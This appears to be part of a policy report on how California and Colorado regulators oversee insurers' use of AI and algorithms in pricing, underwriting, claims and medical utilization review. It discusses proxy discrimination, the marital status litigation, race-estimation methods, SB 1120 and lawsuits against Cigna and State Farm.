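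Imsirovic suggested looking for evidence that oversight had changed something. A company should be able to produce a case in which an employee challenged a model's result, changed it or stopped the process, and to show what it did when monitoring revealed a problem. He considered a monitoring dashboard weak evidence if it never leads to action, and noted that two companies with the same written policy can govern AI very differently. A survey could ask for such examples, although each company would choose its best one.

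Some wrong answers will be honest mistakes. Imsirovic described how a company tries out a tool, more employees start using it and for more purposes, and people notice only later that the procedures around it were never updated. The person who fills in the survey may have the tool listed under its original purpose, or may not have heard of it. A penalty for false answers would not help much to prevent such mistakes.

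Even a correct answer can go out of date quickly. A vendor can update a model without the insurer changing anything, and a system can become more capable while the model stays the same. Imsirovic cited tests by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates AI models, in which researchers raised the computing budget for simulated cyberattacks from 10 million to 100 million tokens, the small units of text that language models process. Performance improved by 59% without any retraining. The tests did not involve insurance, but an inventory that records only a model's name and version would miss a similar change in an insurer's system, or a decision to let a customer service assistant issue payments.

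Examining files would answer some of the questions that a survey leaves open. If an insurer says its adjusters make the final decision on every claim, an examiner could compare the model's recommendation with the adjuster's decision in a sample of 200 claims. If the two always agreed, the model might be very good, or the adjusters might be approving whatever it suggested. Records of how long each adjuster had the file open and what else they read would help distinguish between these explanations. The examiner could also find customers who received less than the policy promised.

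Files show only the cases that occurred. A regulator who tests the model itself can change one fact at a time, such as a house's address or a driver's level of education, and see how much the result changes, if at all. Testing is especially useful for machine learning models, because their rules can't be read from a table. But the regulator needs access to the model, people who know how to test it, and realistic data. A test of last year's version may also reveal little about the current one.

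Both methods are too slow for the department to use on every insurer in the state, but the survey can help it choose where to start. Good candidates would include an insurer that reports testing for bias but cannot say when it last did so, and one that reports no AI in underwriting although an AI vendor names it as an underwriting customer.

Continual testing like the testing Rodriguez reported from Connecticut would spread the work across the industry and catch changes between examinations. But if insurers ran the tests themselves, the regulator would again rely on companies' accounts of their own models unless it repeated some of the tests.

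## Fairness in pricing and underwriting

To set prices, an insurer estimates how much money it needs from all its customers together, then decides how to divide that total among them. Disputes about fair algorithms are mostly about the division, because a new model can raise some people's premiums and lower others' without changing the total.

### From past claims to a premium

If a car insurer expects claims to average $700 per policy next year and needs another $300 per policy for staff, commissions, taxes and profit, its average premium must be $1,000. Its loss ratio, the share of premiums it pays out in claims, is then 70%.

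To divide the total, the insurer compares the past claims of customers with different characteristics. If drivers with high annual mileage have claims that cost 30% more than those of otherwise similar drivers, high mileage gets a relativity of 1.30, which multiplies the base price. Otherwise similar drivers are hard to find because high-mileage drivers may also tend to own newer cars. An actuary who estimated each effect separately would then charge them twice for some of the same claims. A generalized linear model avoids this by estimating all the relativities together.

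A characteristic can get a high relativity even if it doesn't cause accidents. If an insurer leaves mileage out of its model, drivers in a distant suburb will still cost more to insure, and the model will attribute the extra cost to their postal code. A resident who works from home then pays a higher premium because the neighbors have long commutes. If most people in that postal code belong to one protected group, the same process can cause unintentional proxy discrimination.

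### Which facts about a driver may affect the price

California insurers could set rates without the insurance commissioner's approval until voters passed Proposition 103 in 1988. Under the measure, the commissioner may not approve a rate, or leave one in force, if it is "excessive, inadequate, unfairly discriminatory" or breaks the state's other rules on rates. An inadequate rate is too low to cover the claims. The legislature needs a two-thirds majority to amend these provisions, according to the California Court of Appeal's July 2026 ruling in *Ison v. Lara*.

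Proposition 103 also regulates which factors insurers use to price car insurance. They must use three, in decreasing order of importance: the driver's safety record, annual mileage and years of driving experience. They may add optional factors, such as vehicle type and academic standing, if the commissioner has adopted them by regulation and they have "a substantial relationship to the risk of loss". No factor may be based on race, language, color, religion, national origin, ancestry, age, political affiliation or sexual orientation. Kiplinger's *A California Court Just Upheld Higher Insurance Rates for Single Drivers* lists California as one of four states that ban credit scores in car insurance pricing.

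For California car insurers, using any criterion to set prices without the insurance commissioner's approval counts as unfair discrimination, even if it predicts claims well. If a machine learning program found that people who buy insurance after midnight have more accidents, an insurer could not charge them more unless the commissioner first approved time of purchase as a criterion.

Each car insurer files a class plan, which lists its rating factors and discounts, along with historical loss data for the categories within each factor. The department checks that the data support the relativities (the price differences between categories) and that each factor has the weight the regulations specify. This procedure suits a table of relativities, but a model made of hundreds of decision trees has no such table. The rules therefore probably keep the least transparent models out of the final calculation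 of car premiums. Insurers could still use such models indirectly, for example by using machine learning to sort cars into the classes they file under type of vehicle.

The list of factors applies only to car insurance. The department must also approve home insurers' rates, but it uses the general standard, so more depends on how it interprets "unfairly discriminatory".

### The dispute over marital status

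Marital status has been an optional factor since 1996. In 2005 the legislature added it to the characteristics protected by the Unruh Civil Rights Act, which forbids businesses to discriminate. Proposition 103 makes insurers subject to that act, including later amendments, so using the factor would seem to have become illegal in 2005. Adamma Ison and other unmarried policyholders argued this in a 2022 lawsuit and alleged that they paid about $56 to $100 more than married people. They did not dispute that marital status helps predict losses.

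They lost by two judges to one. The act contains a clause saying that it gives nobody a right that is "conditioned or limited by law". The majority held that the 1996 regulation counted as law, so it took precedence over the act. Presiding Justice Alison Tucher dissented. She agreed that insurers must comply with later civil rights amendments, but argued that the statutes authorizing the regulation had in effect changed along with the act, according to Rosanes (2026), in *Court upholds marital status as valid auto rating factor in California*.

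On 16 September, two months after successfully defending the regulation in court, Lara proposed to end the use of marital status in car insurance rates. In a statement quoted in Insurance Journal's *California Insurance Commissioner Proposes End to Marital Status Use in Auto Rates* (2026), he said that prices should depend on how people drive, not on "personal circumstances that have nothing to do with" their driving. Insurers reply that single drivers have more collisions and a higher risk of injury. NBC Palm Springs (2026) reported that insurers typically charge single drivers 5% to 15% more. By 4 December, the department had not announced a final version of the rule.

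Insurers are defending the factor's accuracy, while Lara is objecting to charging people for a statistical pattern they can't change by driving better. The department can therefore decide that an accurate variable is unfair without evidence of a faulty model.

An insurer that stops using marital status to set prices still has to cover the same total cost. If half of its customers are single and pay $1,100, and the other half are married and pay $1,000, a uniform price would have to be $1,050. Part of the price difference may remain, because when the insurer estimates its model again without marital status, some of the extra cost will shift to permitted characteristics that single people tend to share, perhaps the type of car they own. A regulator who wants single and married drivers to pay the same would have to check the new relativities as well as the list of factors.

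### Outside challenges to a rate

Proposition 103 also lets members of the public take part in rate proceedings as intervenors. Intervenors, such as Consumer Watchdog, can seek compensation for their work, which policyholders can end up paying. An intervenor with its own actuary can question a model that the department's staff have accepted.

Intervenors received more than $14.4 million from 2013 to 2026, according to the California Department of Insurance's *Commissioner Lara's landmark transparency and accountability reforms now in effect* (2026). The department says its own reviews saved Californians $6.6 billion in premiums from 2019 through 2025, but it does not separate cases in which intervenors took part. Under a regulation that took effect in August, intervenors who want compensation may have to disclose their funding and any conflicts of interest.

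Consumer Watchdog objects that the regulation prevents challenges to rate increases below 7%. Lara called such criticism false when he advanced the rule in April, saying that "the right to intervene remains untouched" and that only the conditions for compensation would change, InsuranceNewsNet reported. The department cites a Farmers homeowners rate request, which it cut from 6.9% to about 1.5%, as an example of what its staff can do alone. If Consumer Watchdog has read the rule correctly, intervenors could no longer contest a similar request.

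A threshold of this kind would matter a great deal for pricing models. An insurer that replaces its model can raise one customer's premium by 30% and cut another's by 20% while the total stays the same, so the average increase in its filing is zero.

Since October, insurers have also been able to request a voluntary review before they file. The department can then publish its first estimate of the proper rate range, problems in the submission and projected savings, according to Insurance Journal's *California Adds Voluntary Review Before Insurers File Rate Applications* (2026). Outsiders can therefore learn of a dispute earlier, but those items mainly concern how much the insurer collects overall. Someone worried about a particular relativity would still have to look in the filing itself.

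### Decisions that price review may miss

Home insurers were more likely to be using or considering AI in underwriting (62%) than in marketing (53%) or rating (46%), according to NAIC surveys reported in *Artificial Intelligence and Insurance Regulation* (Cole, Fier and Marzen, 2026). Among car insurers, surveyed earlier, the figures were 31% for underwriting, 53% for marketing and 40% for rating. California was not among the states that ran these surveys, so Californian companies may differ, but reviewing rates alone would probably miss much of what insurers do with models.

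Marketing is the easiest use of AI to miss. Suppose an insurer shows advertisements for its cheapest policy mostly to people in wealthy neighborhoods. Everyone who applies pays the approved price, so the rate filing looks normal. The people who never saw the advertisements insure with a more expensive company and have no reason to complain.

Risk scores have more serious consequences when insurers use them to decide eligibility rather than price. Harvey Rosenfield of Consumer Watchdog, who wrote Proposition 103, told the department's 2022 workshop that home insurers use wildfire risk scores to decide whom to cover as well as what to charge. Rosenfield (2022), *Comments of Harvey Rosenfield, Consumer Watchdog*, says that hundreds of thousands of Californians have lost home insurance because of these scores, but gives no source for the number. The department was then preparing a regulation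 that would require insurers to disclose their wildfire risk models and to offer discounts to homeowners who protect their property. Consumer Watchdog complained that insurers could still refuse or drop customers because of their scores. If so, the use of scores to set premiums would get more advance scrutiny than their use to deny coverage.

The same gap could affect the use of the model described earlier, which scores roofs from aerial photographs. Even if the model is accurate, it may lead insurers to drop more customers in poorer neighborhoods, where owners can less easily afford a new roof. If it mistakes shadows for damage, a customer with a sound roof loses coverage too. California law forbids discrimination in nonrenewals as well as in rates, so the department can act in either case. But it may not find out about the problem until after customers have lost their policies.

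The commissioner can sometimes stop nonrenewals regardless of the score. After wildfire emergencies, Commissioner Lara protected 50,000 people in three counties from nonrenewal on 10 November and residents of Humboldt and Del Norte counties on 25 November, according to the California Department of Insurance. These protections cover particular places after a fire and involve no check of whether an insurer's model was right about anyone.

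Review can also miss price optimization, in which an insurer charges more to customers whom its data show to be unlikely to leave. A 2015 department bulletin confirmed that this is unlawful because premiums must reflect risk. Rosenfield says that a four-year inquiry found evidence of the practice at Farmers, which settled a class action without any penalty from the department. An expert for Consumer Watchdog, one side in a contested case against Allstate, estimated that the insurer had overcharged its customers by about $1 billion since 2012. Both cases concern prices that the insurers were already charging.

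### The 2022 bulletin and the argument over opaque models

On 30 June 2022 Lara issued a bulletin reminding insurers that existing discrimination law applies to their data and algorithms in every part of the business, including marketing and underwriting. The California Department of Insurance (2022) reserved the right to examine insurers' models and threatened to discipline companies that broke the law. Insurers must do "their own due diligence" before they use a rating, underwriting, marketing or fraud tool, according to McDermott Will & Emery's *Insurance Regulators Examine Private Passenger Auto Insurance*.

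The bulletin's most important passage concerns "purportedly neutral individual characteristics" that act as proxies for prohibited ones and result in racial bias, unfair discrimination or disparate impact. A practice has a disparate impact if it harms a protected group more than others, whatever the company intended. Carlton Fields' *California Throws Shade at Insurance Industry's Use of Big Data and Algorithms* reports that the department considers some kinds of data suspect, including geographical and homeownership data. Taken literally, the disparate impact standard is demanding, since almost any useful variable will affect some groups more than others. When it announced the bulletin, the department did not say how large a difference would be too large or how insurers should measure it.

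Rosenfield argues for enforcing existing law, which requires insurers to justify their rates in public with verifiable data. Companies claim that their wildfire scores and telematics algorithms, which predict accidents from records of how and where people drive, are trade secrets. He calls such a system a "smart black box" and argues that an insurer using one has not justified its price, because the public cannot check the calculation.

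The argument is strong against a pricing model that even the department can't inspect, because the department would have no basis for approving the rate. It is weaker if staff can examine the model in confidence, though whether confidential review is enough depends on how much secrecy the law allows a vendor. It is also weaker for marketing, where insurers have no rate to justify. Consumer Watchdog (2025), a brief supporting the plaintiffs in the marital status case, went further and argued that Proposition 103 puts fairness and civil rights above purely actuarial principles. The plaintiffs lost, but the majority agreed that the commissioner may not approve rates that violate the Unruh Act.

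Insurers do not appear to have published a direct reply to Rosenfield's 2022 statement. In other disputes, they have argued that a price difference is fair if claims data support it. Life insurers defend conventional formulas as transparent, which answers his complaint about formulas that insurers have filed but not his complaint about scores they keep secret.

### Two groups with the same loss ratio

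An invented example shows why the two sides can disagree about the same figures. A car insurer has equal numbers of customers in groups A and B. Members of A average $1,000 in premiums and $700 in claims, while members of B average $1,250 and $875. B pays 25% more, but its claims are also 25% higher, so the loss ratio is 70% for both groups.

The insurer passes a fairness test that requires each group to get back the same share of its premiums in claims, but fails one that requires both groups to pay the same on average. No pricing scheme could pass both tests as long as the groups' claims differ. Charging everyone $1,125 would equalize the premiums, but the insurer would then pay out 62% of A's premiums in claims and 78% of B's, so A would be subsidizing B. Some people would consider that subsidy reasonable for the sake of equality, and others would consider it discrimination against A.

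The loss ratio test does catch some abuses. If the insurer found that members of B seldom shop around and charged them another $50 for that reason, their loss ratio would fall to about 67%. It can miss a proxy, however. Suppose that mileage is all that really matters. Low-mileage drivers have average claims of $525 and high-mileage drivers $1,050, whichever group they belong to. Two-thirds of A drive little, and two-thirds of B drive a lot. Suppose also that A and B live in different postal codes. The insurer could set prices by mileage or by postal code:

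| Driver | Average claims | Price set by mileage | Price set by postal code |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, low mileage | $525 | $750 | $1,000 |
| A, high mileage | $1,050 | $1,500 | $1,000 |
| B, low mileage | $525 | $750 | $1,250 |
| B, high mileage | $1,050 | $1,500 | $1,250 |

Either way, A pays $1,000 on average, B pays $1,250 and both loss ratios are 70%, so a regulator who had only these group figures could not tell the two schemes apart. Drivers with the same risk pay the same price when the insurer uses mileage, but when it uses postal code, a member of B pays 25% more than a member of A with the same mileage. Low-mileage members of B do worst, each paying $1,250 to insure against $525 of claims.

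Comparing drivers with equal risk reveals the proxy only if the regulator has mileage data. Proposition 103 gives some protection here, because it requires car insurers to give mileage more weight than any optional factor. Home insurers have no such list of rating factors, so the department would have to work out what a variable such as location stands in for.

No test can settle whether charging by mileage is fair in this example. Members of B may drive more because they cannot afford to live near their jobs. Charging by mileage is accurate and treats equal risks equally, but they would then pay higher premiums because of a disadvantage that the insurer did not create.

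### Testing when nobody has recorded race

Insurers can't legally collect some protected data, such as race, which raises the question of how they can correct bias (Insurance Journal, 2022). The usual solution is to estimate each customer's race from their name and address.

One method is Bayesian Improved First Name Surname Geocoding, or BIFSG. It starts with the proportion of people with a given surname who belong to each group, then adjusts for how common the first name is in each group and how much of each group lives in the customer's neighborhood. For group $r$, surname $s$, first name $f$ and neighborhood $g$:

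$$P(r \mid s,f,g) \propto P(r \mid s)\,P(f \mid r)\,P(g \mid r)$$

Suppose 30% of people with a customer's surname belong to group B and the rest to group A, so the odds that the customer belongs to B are 30 to 70. If members of B are four times as likely as members of A to live in the customer's neighborhood, the odds become 120 to 70, a probability of 63%. If the customer's first name is also twice as common in B, the odds rise to 240 to 70 and the probability to 77%. Someone who then labels the customer as B has a 23% chance of being wrong.

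The formula also assumes that within each group, first names are unrelated to surname or neighborhood, which is only roughly true. The estimate may be misleading for people who take a spouse's surname or whose parents are from different groups.

Random labeling mistakes make a disparity look smaller. If 10% of the people labeled A really belong to B, and 10% of those labeled B belong to A, the premiums in the example would appear to average $1,025 and $1,225, a gap of $200 instead of $250.

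Mistakes linked to location can have the opposite effect and overstate the price gap. Suppose an insurer charges $1,300 in the north of a city and $1,000 in the south, and 80% of B and 20% of A live in the north. The true averages are $1,240 for B and $1,060 for A, a gap of $180. An analyst who guessed race from location alone would label everyone in the north as B and everyone in the south as A, and report a gap of $300. Adding names should reduce the error, but probably not remove it, because the address affects both the estimate of race and the price. An insurer could reasonably object to a penalty based only on such an estimate, but using the method to choose which models to examine more closely is much easier to defend.

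### What comparisons of real prices have found

A regulator can test how a permitted characteristic affects prices by requesting quotes for imaginary customers who differ only in that characteristic. In April 2025 the Consumer Federation of America, an advocacy group, did this with marital status at five large car insurers, keeping driving history and everything else the same. Four of the five added a surcharge based on marital status. The group cited the finding in its *Amicus Brief Opposing Use of Marital Status in Auto Insurance* (2025), which it filed in support of the plaintiffs in the California case.

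Because only marital status changed, the test is good evidence that the four companies charged more because of it. But five companies are too few to represent a whole market, and quotes for imaginary drivers do not show how many real people pay the surcharge. Most importantly, quotes contain no claims data, so the group's test cannot show whether single drivers pay more than their extra risk would justify. The plaintiffs did not dispute that the risk differs. The department could investigate this by comparing each surcharge with the loss data in the company's class plan.

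The department has studied a disparity related to race without individual records of race. In 2019 it looked at affinity programs, through which insurers give lower prices to people in certain professions or with more education. Rosenfield quotes its conclusion that the programs "disproportionately and adversely" affect drivers in ZIP codes with lower incomes, less education and a smaller share of non-Hispanic White residents. A finding about ZIP codes can't show which individuals paid more. The quoted conclusion also doesn't compare premiums with claims, so in the terms of the invented example, it is closer to a test of equal prices than of equal loss ratios.

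Rosenfield considers these discounts illegal because occupation and education are not on the list of permitted factors. Consumer Watchdog and ten other groups petitioned Lara to ban them in 2019, and he declined. The California Assembly Insurance Committee's *The Uncertain Future of Auto and Home Group Insurance* describes a legal difficulty with the petition. Under a separate provision, group rates are not unfairly discriminatory "if they are averaged broadly among persons insured under the group plan". The petitioners seemed to assume that this provision did not apply. As with marital status, evidence of a disparity did not settle whether the disparity was lawful.

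### Colorado has a definition but no test

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 21-169* (2021) defines when an insurer's use of outside consumer data, or of a model that relies on it, is unfair discrimination. The data or model must correlate with race or another protected characteristic, the result must be disproportionately negative for that group, and the negative result must exceed "the reasonable correlation" to losses and other underwriting costs. In the example of A and B, the premiums would probably be lawful if the regulator looked only at averages, because B's higher price matches its higher claims. The legislature did not say whether to compare averages or drivers with equal risk.

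The Colorado Division of Insurance's *Draft Proposed New Regulation 10-2-xx* proposed an answer for life insurance. Insurers would have used BIFSG to place applicants in four categories (Hispanic, Black, Asian Pacific Islander and White), then used regressions to compare approval rates and premiums. They could have adjusted for policy type, amount of coverage, age, gender and tobacco use. They would have had to test further if they found a statistically significant difference of at least five percentage points in approval rates, or one that put a group's premium rate at least 5% above the average for all policies. In the invented example, B's average premium is 11% above the overall average of $1,125, so a car insurer using the same threshold would have to keep testing.

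In the final step, an insurer would have looked for the variable responsible by fitting two regressions of premiums, one on all the variables in use and another that added estimated race. If adding estimated race changed the coefficient of any outside variable, the regulator would have treated that variable as unfairly discriminatory.

This step has a serious flaw. In the postal code scheme, location alone determines the premium, so the first regression explains the price completely. Adding estimated race changes nothing, so an obvious proxy passes. If the pricing formula is more complicated and the regression fits it imperfectly, the coefficients will likely change slightly even when no variable is acting as a proxy. The draft sets no minimum size for such a change, so a harmless variable could fail. A better test would use claims as the outcome, which would show that postal code predicts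 nothing once mileage is in the model.

The American Academy of Actuaries (2023) supported Colorado's aim and commented on the design of the test. Life insurers were more hostile to the state's approach. Brian Bayerle of their trade council called an early draft rule "extremely prescriptive" and said its detail appeared unworkable, as Morelli reported in *Colorado rule bars AI, data discrimination in life insurance*.

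Colorado has never adopted the test, but its governance rules took effect first for life insurers and then, on 15 October 2025, for car and health insurers. Under the Colorado Division of Insurance's *Amended Regulation 10-1-1* (2025), a company that uses outside consumer data must keep an inventory of the data and models, monitor how the models perform and have its board or a board committee oversee the work. It must also give customers enough information to respond to an adverse decision. For car insurers, outside data includes credit scores, shopping habits and records of driving behavior. The 2021 law's protected characteristics include religion, sex and disability, but the governance rules require insurers to look for unfair discrimination only by race.

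Car and health insurers had to send their first full compliance reports by 1 July 2026. An officer must attest that the company complies, or the company must submit a plan to correct the problem. The report cannot exceed ten pages, so the regulator gets a summary and has to ask for the underlying documents.

The regulation also requires insurers to describe the tests they have run for unfair discrimination, using methods that the regulator sets. The regulator has not set any, so on 10 June 2026 it reissued a bulletin that waives this part of the report for all three kinds of insurer, according to ResourcePro's *Colorado Amended Bulletin B-10.004*. The waiver lasts until the state adopts testing rules for each type of insurance. Five years after the law passed, a Colorado car insurer must be able to list its models and the job titles of the people responsible for them, but the state has not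 told it how to test whether those models overcharge customers of a particular race.

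## Human oversight of claims and medical decisions

A pricing model affects every customer, usually by a modest amount, while a claims model affects only people who have just had a fire, an accident or an illness and cannot take the loss to another insurer. Insurers often reassure regulators that an employee checks the model's work. The value of that assurance depends partly on whether the model only informs the employee, recommends an outcome or decides without anyone's approval. Insurers must choose among these three roles in Exhibit C of the AI Systems Evaluation Tool.

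### A burst pipe, from first report to appeal

Suppose a pipe bursts and ruins a homeowner's kitchen floor, and she reports it through her insurer's app. A language model may summarize her account for the adjuster, the employee who investigates and values the claim. The summary only informs the adjuster's decision. The model might also recommend a cause of loss, which matters because home policies usually cover a sudden leak but not slow seepage. If the app records "seepage" and nobody checks, the model has in effect decided the claim before an adjuster opens the file.

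The insurer then sorts its claims, sending simple ones down a fast track and difficult ones to senior adjusters. Software can score a claim's complexity for the supervisor who assigns it, recommend a track, or assign the track itself. Automatic sorting can harm claimants even though it denies no claims, because the slow track can mean more paperwork and extra weeks of waiting for home repairs.

An image model estimates damage from photographs, listing what needs replacing and what it will cost. An adjuster can take the list on a visit or edit it as a draft offer. In the fully automatic version, the app might offer a homeowner $6,200, which she accepts by tapping a button. Photographs can't show water under the floorboards, so approval by an adjuster who sees only the same photographs adds little.

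An insurer can give investigators a fraud score as information, attach a recommendation to investigate, or use the score to hold payment automatically. Even a good model may flag more honest claims than fraudulent ones. If 200 of 10,000 claims are fraudulent, for example, a model that flags 80% of the fraudulent claims and 5% of the honest ones will flag 160 fraudulent claims and 490 honest ones. About three-quarters of the flagged claims are then honest. The model is still useful because investigators can review 650 files instead of 10,000. Automatic holds are harder to defend because they would delay payment to 490 honest customers.

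Finally, the insurer pays the claim in full, pays part of it or denies it. A homeowner who disagrees can ask the insurer to review the decision, complain to the department or sue. A model can summarize the homeowner's objection for the employee who reviews it, recommend a reply or reject the objection without an employee's review. A second review is most useful when a different person does it and has new evidence, such as a plumber's report. An employee who runs the same photographs through the same model will probably get the same answer.

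Insurers can buy these steps separately. Lawson, Wang and Hopkins (2025), in *Tracking The Evolution Of AI Insurance Regulation In 2025*, name Tractable as a leading vendor for claims assessment and Shift for fraud detection. They also write that industry publications and consulting firms were documenting real use of AI agents in claims processing by mid-2025, but a year later Imsirovic described most agents as early pilots. An agent that handled the whole claim would be hard to classify step by step. Each summary might seem only to provide information, even though it fed the next step and no employee saw any of the summaries before the payment.

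### A request for a knee scan

For example, a doctor might ask a health insurer to approve a patient's knee scan when the insurer's criteria require six weeks of physiotherapy first. Software sorts the request as urgent or routine when it arrives and compares the patient's records with the criteria. If the software only reports that it found no physiotherapy, it is informing a clinician, but if it adds "criteria not met, deny", it is making a recommendation. If it sends the denial itself, it is making the decision, which California law forbids.

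An insurer's software may report that a patient had no physiotherapy when she had it at a clinic whose notes never reached the insurer. A clinician who reads only the software's summary will agree with it, however carefully he reads. Someone has to call the doctor or ask for the missing notes to find the mistake. The patient can send the notes on appeal if the insurer explains in the denial letter that they were the problem. Fraud checks on medical claims often come later, when the bill arrives, and may concern the provider instead of the patient.

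### What the fair claims rules require

California's fair claims regulations date from the early 1990s, but they bind the insurer whether a person or a program does the work. The California Department of Insurance's *Accusation, Order to Show Cause, Notice of Penalties, Notice of Hearing* (2026), its case against State Farm General over the Los Angeles fires, sets out the main deadlines. An insurer must begin any necessary investigation within 15 calendar days of receiving notice of a claim. Once it has proof of the claim, it has 40 days to accept or deny the claim, and if it needs longer, it must write to the customer every 30 days. After accepting a claim, it normally has 30 days to pay.

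The investigation must also be thorough, fair and objective. An insurer that rejected the burst pipe claim based only on photographs, after the homeowner had mentioned water under the floor, would struggle to meet that standard even if an adjuster had signed the rejection.

Property Insurance Coverage Law Blog's *Know the Regs to Use the Regs* quotes the regulation, which requires insurers to deny claims in writing and list every factual and legal basis for the denial. "Our system could not validate your loss" would probably not be enough, because the insurer needs to cite a fact about the loss and a provision of the policy or the law. If the insurer's model produces only a score, an employee has to find the reasons independently or risk inventing them afterward.

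The record-keeping rule may be the most useful one for examining insurers' use of AI. The California Code of Regulations' *File and Record Documentation* requires a claim file to contain all documents, notes and work papers that reasonably pertain to the claim, in enough detail for an examiner to reconstruct what happened and when. Insurers must keep files for the current year and the four before it. A model's recommendation seems to count as a work paper, though the rule does not mention models. If the insurer saves only the adjuster's final figure, an examiner cannot tell whether the adjuster changed the model's recommendation.

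The State Farm General case shows how the department enforces these rules. The department's examiners reviewed a random sample of 220 fire claims and found 398 violations in 114 of them. In one file, the company allegedly waited 88 days to investigate. In another, the customer allegedly had to deal with 12 claims handlers within four months. These are charges, and the company is entitled to a hearing. Both examples concern slow and confused work by people, and nothing in them suggests that an AI model caused it.

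Penalties for such violations are about to rise. The governor has signed SB 876, a bill on disaster claims that became law on 27 September (GovBuddy, *SB 876*, 2026). While the bill was pending, the California Department of Insurance (2026) said the bill would double penalties for breaking claims settlement laws during declared emergencies. The governor vetoed a companion bill that would have had the department publish quarterly data on each insurer's compliance with fire claim deadlines (GovBuddy, *SB 878*, 2026). Those data could have helped show whether insurers that automate their claims pay sooner.

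### Medical necessity and SB 1120

The California Legislature addressed AI in medical decisions with *Senate Bill No. 1120* (2024), which covers any "artificial intelligence, algorithm, or other software tool" that an insurer or its contractor uses in utilization review. The law applies to hand-written rules as well as language models, so an insurer can't avoid it by arguing that its tool isn't AI.

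The tool may not "deny, delay, or modify health care services" on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues, may determine medical necessity. That person must consider the treating doctor's recommendation and the patient's history and individual circumstances. The tool must also use the patient's own clinical information, not solely data about a group. In the knee example, software could flag the missing physiotherapy, but it could not refuse the scan on the grounds that most patients with similar knees recover without one.

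The law is less clear about whether software may approve requests. Its ban on decisions by software leaves out the word "approve", which suggests that a program may approve a request by itself. But the next sentence reserves every determination of medical necessity for clinicians, and approving a scan as necessary would seem to be one. Allowing automated approvals makes more practical sense, since patients get routine treatment sooner and clinicians can concentrate on doubtful cases. It also fits another part of the law, which says that only a clinician may deny or change a request but lets other staff approve one.

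Using software to sort requests raises a similar difficulty. If the software sends a request to a slow queue, it may cause a delay that the law forbids, even though a physician eventually decides. Deadlines limit such delays. Insurers have five business days to decide most requests made before or during treatment, counted from when they receive the information they reasonably need, and at most 72 hours when the patient faces a serious and imminent threat.

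After a denial, the patient must receive the clinical reasons and the criteria used, and the treating doctor must receive the name and direct telephone number of the professional responsible. The doctor can call and ask what the reviewer read, which makes it harder for a reviewer to conceal signing a denial without reading the records. But the law sets no minimum review time and does not require insurers to log which records the reviewer opened. A clinician who clicks "deny" without reading the records breaks the law, but the insurer's ordinary paperwork might not show it.

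The Department of Managed Health Care (DMHC) and the insurance commissioner each enforce SB 1120 for the companies they regulate. Both can inspect the software and, after notice and an opportunity for a hearing, impose a penalty for each failure to comply. The DMHC must also check compliance during its periodic onsite surveys of health plans. The bill doesn't require similar routine checks by the commissioner, so the RUAI Survey could help the commissioner choose which health insurers to inspect.

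In May 2025 the California Department of Insurance issued guidance on the law, titled *Use of Artificial Intelligence, Algorithms and Other Software Tools in Utilization Management*. Most of it restates the statute, but it adds that federal rules against discrimination in health care also apply to these tools, and that insurers subject to those rules must continually look for and reduce the risk of discrimination. The guidance does not explain what a clinician must do for a review to be genuine.

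### The lawsuit against Cigna

*Kisting-Leung v. Cigna*, a proposed class action that began in federal court in Sacramento in July 2023, before SB 1120 existed, centers on whether physicians meaningfully reviewed claims. The plaintiffs say in the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025) that Cigna's physicians used a program called PxDx to reject thousands of claims "en masse without meaningful medical review". The name is short for "procedure-to-diagnosis", which suggests that the program compares a treatment with the patient's diagnosis. If the allegation is true, the software effectively made decisions that were formally the physicians'.

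In its answer to the complaint, Cigna (2025) denied that PxDx is an "algorithm". It also denied that its decisions on the plaintiffs' claims violated ERISA, the federal law on employee benefits. Whether PxDx is an algorithm would matter less under SB 1120, because that law also covers any "other software tool".

On 31 March 2025 Judge Dale Drozd let some of the plaintiffs pursue claims against Cigna for unfair competition and for breach of fiduciary duty, the duty to act in the interest of a benefit plan's members. He did so because Cigna's own requirements called for a human doctor to evaluate the need for care, according to Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025). He dismissed the claims for the benefits themselves but allowed the plaintiffs to amend them, according to Bloomberg Government's *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit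 Gets Court's Go-Ahead* (2025). He ruled only on which claims could continue, and no court has found that Cigna did what the plaintiffs allege.

Three of the six plaintiffs, including Suzanne Kisting-Leung, after whom the case is named, could not show that Cigna had used its PxDx program to deny their treatment, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*. Patients have little way of knowing which program an insurer used on their claims, and a lawsuit can fail if they guess wrong.

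A fourth plaintiff left the case in August 2026, as the *Stipulation of Dismissal of Plaintiff Abdulhussein Abbas* (2026) records, and two remain. In a *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026) later that month, both sides asked the judge to approve a new timetable. By then Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents. The proposed timetable would give the plaintiffs until 29 October to ask for permission to represent a class, and Cigna until 11 January 2027 to respond. The last brief would come in March, so a ruling is unlikely before the spring. An earlier order set the trial for the end of November 2027.

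### The lawsuits against State Farm

In *Kelly v. State Farm*, filed in federal court in Alabama, Gregory and Annette Kelly seek $372,437.36 for lightning and water damage to their Montgomery home, along with other relief. The Kellys, who are elderly and disabled, allege that State Farm used "cheat and defeat AI algorithms" and so gave their claims more scrutiny than those of white customers (Romero, 2025, *State Farm hit with lawsuit as policyholders claim AI-driven discrimination*). They also accuse its contractors of filing false reports about the damage. The court had made no findings when Romero reported on the case in October 2025, and no later ruling appears to be public. The reported allegations do not identify a particular model or explain how it worked.

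An older Illinois case about the same problem, *Huskey v. State Farm*, has progressed further. Black homeowners allege in the suit, filed in December 2022, that fraud-detection software subjected their claims to extra paperwork and delay. In September 2023, a judge let part of the case continue, ruling that the homeowners had adequately connected statistical evidence of a racial disparity to State Farm's claims algorithms. The judge was assessing only the complaint, and no court has decided whether the software discriminated.

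In *Huskey v. State Farm Fire & Casualty Company*, State Farm wanted the first round of evidence gathering to cover only machine learning and AI tools, according to the docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse. The magistrate judge called this too narrow and extended it to all "algorithmic decision-making tools" that separate potentially fraudulent or complex claims from simple ones. He noted in February 2024 that neither the plaintiffs nor the court knew whether such tools existed, and that "State Farm did not seem entirely sure". Two years later the parties were still gathering evidence. A survey requiring each insurer to list its sorting tools could produce this information in weeks.

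### How good a check is human sign-off?

People tend to accept a machine's suggestion even when they have reason to doubt it, which psychologists call automation bias. An insurer can encourage this unintentionally. If agreeing with the model takes one click and disagreeing requires a written explanation, a reviewer with a heavy caseload will agree more often.

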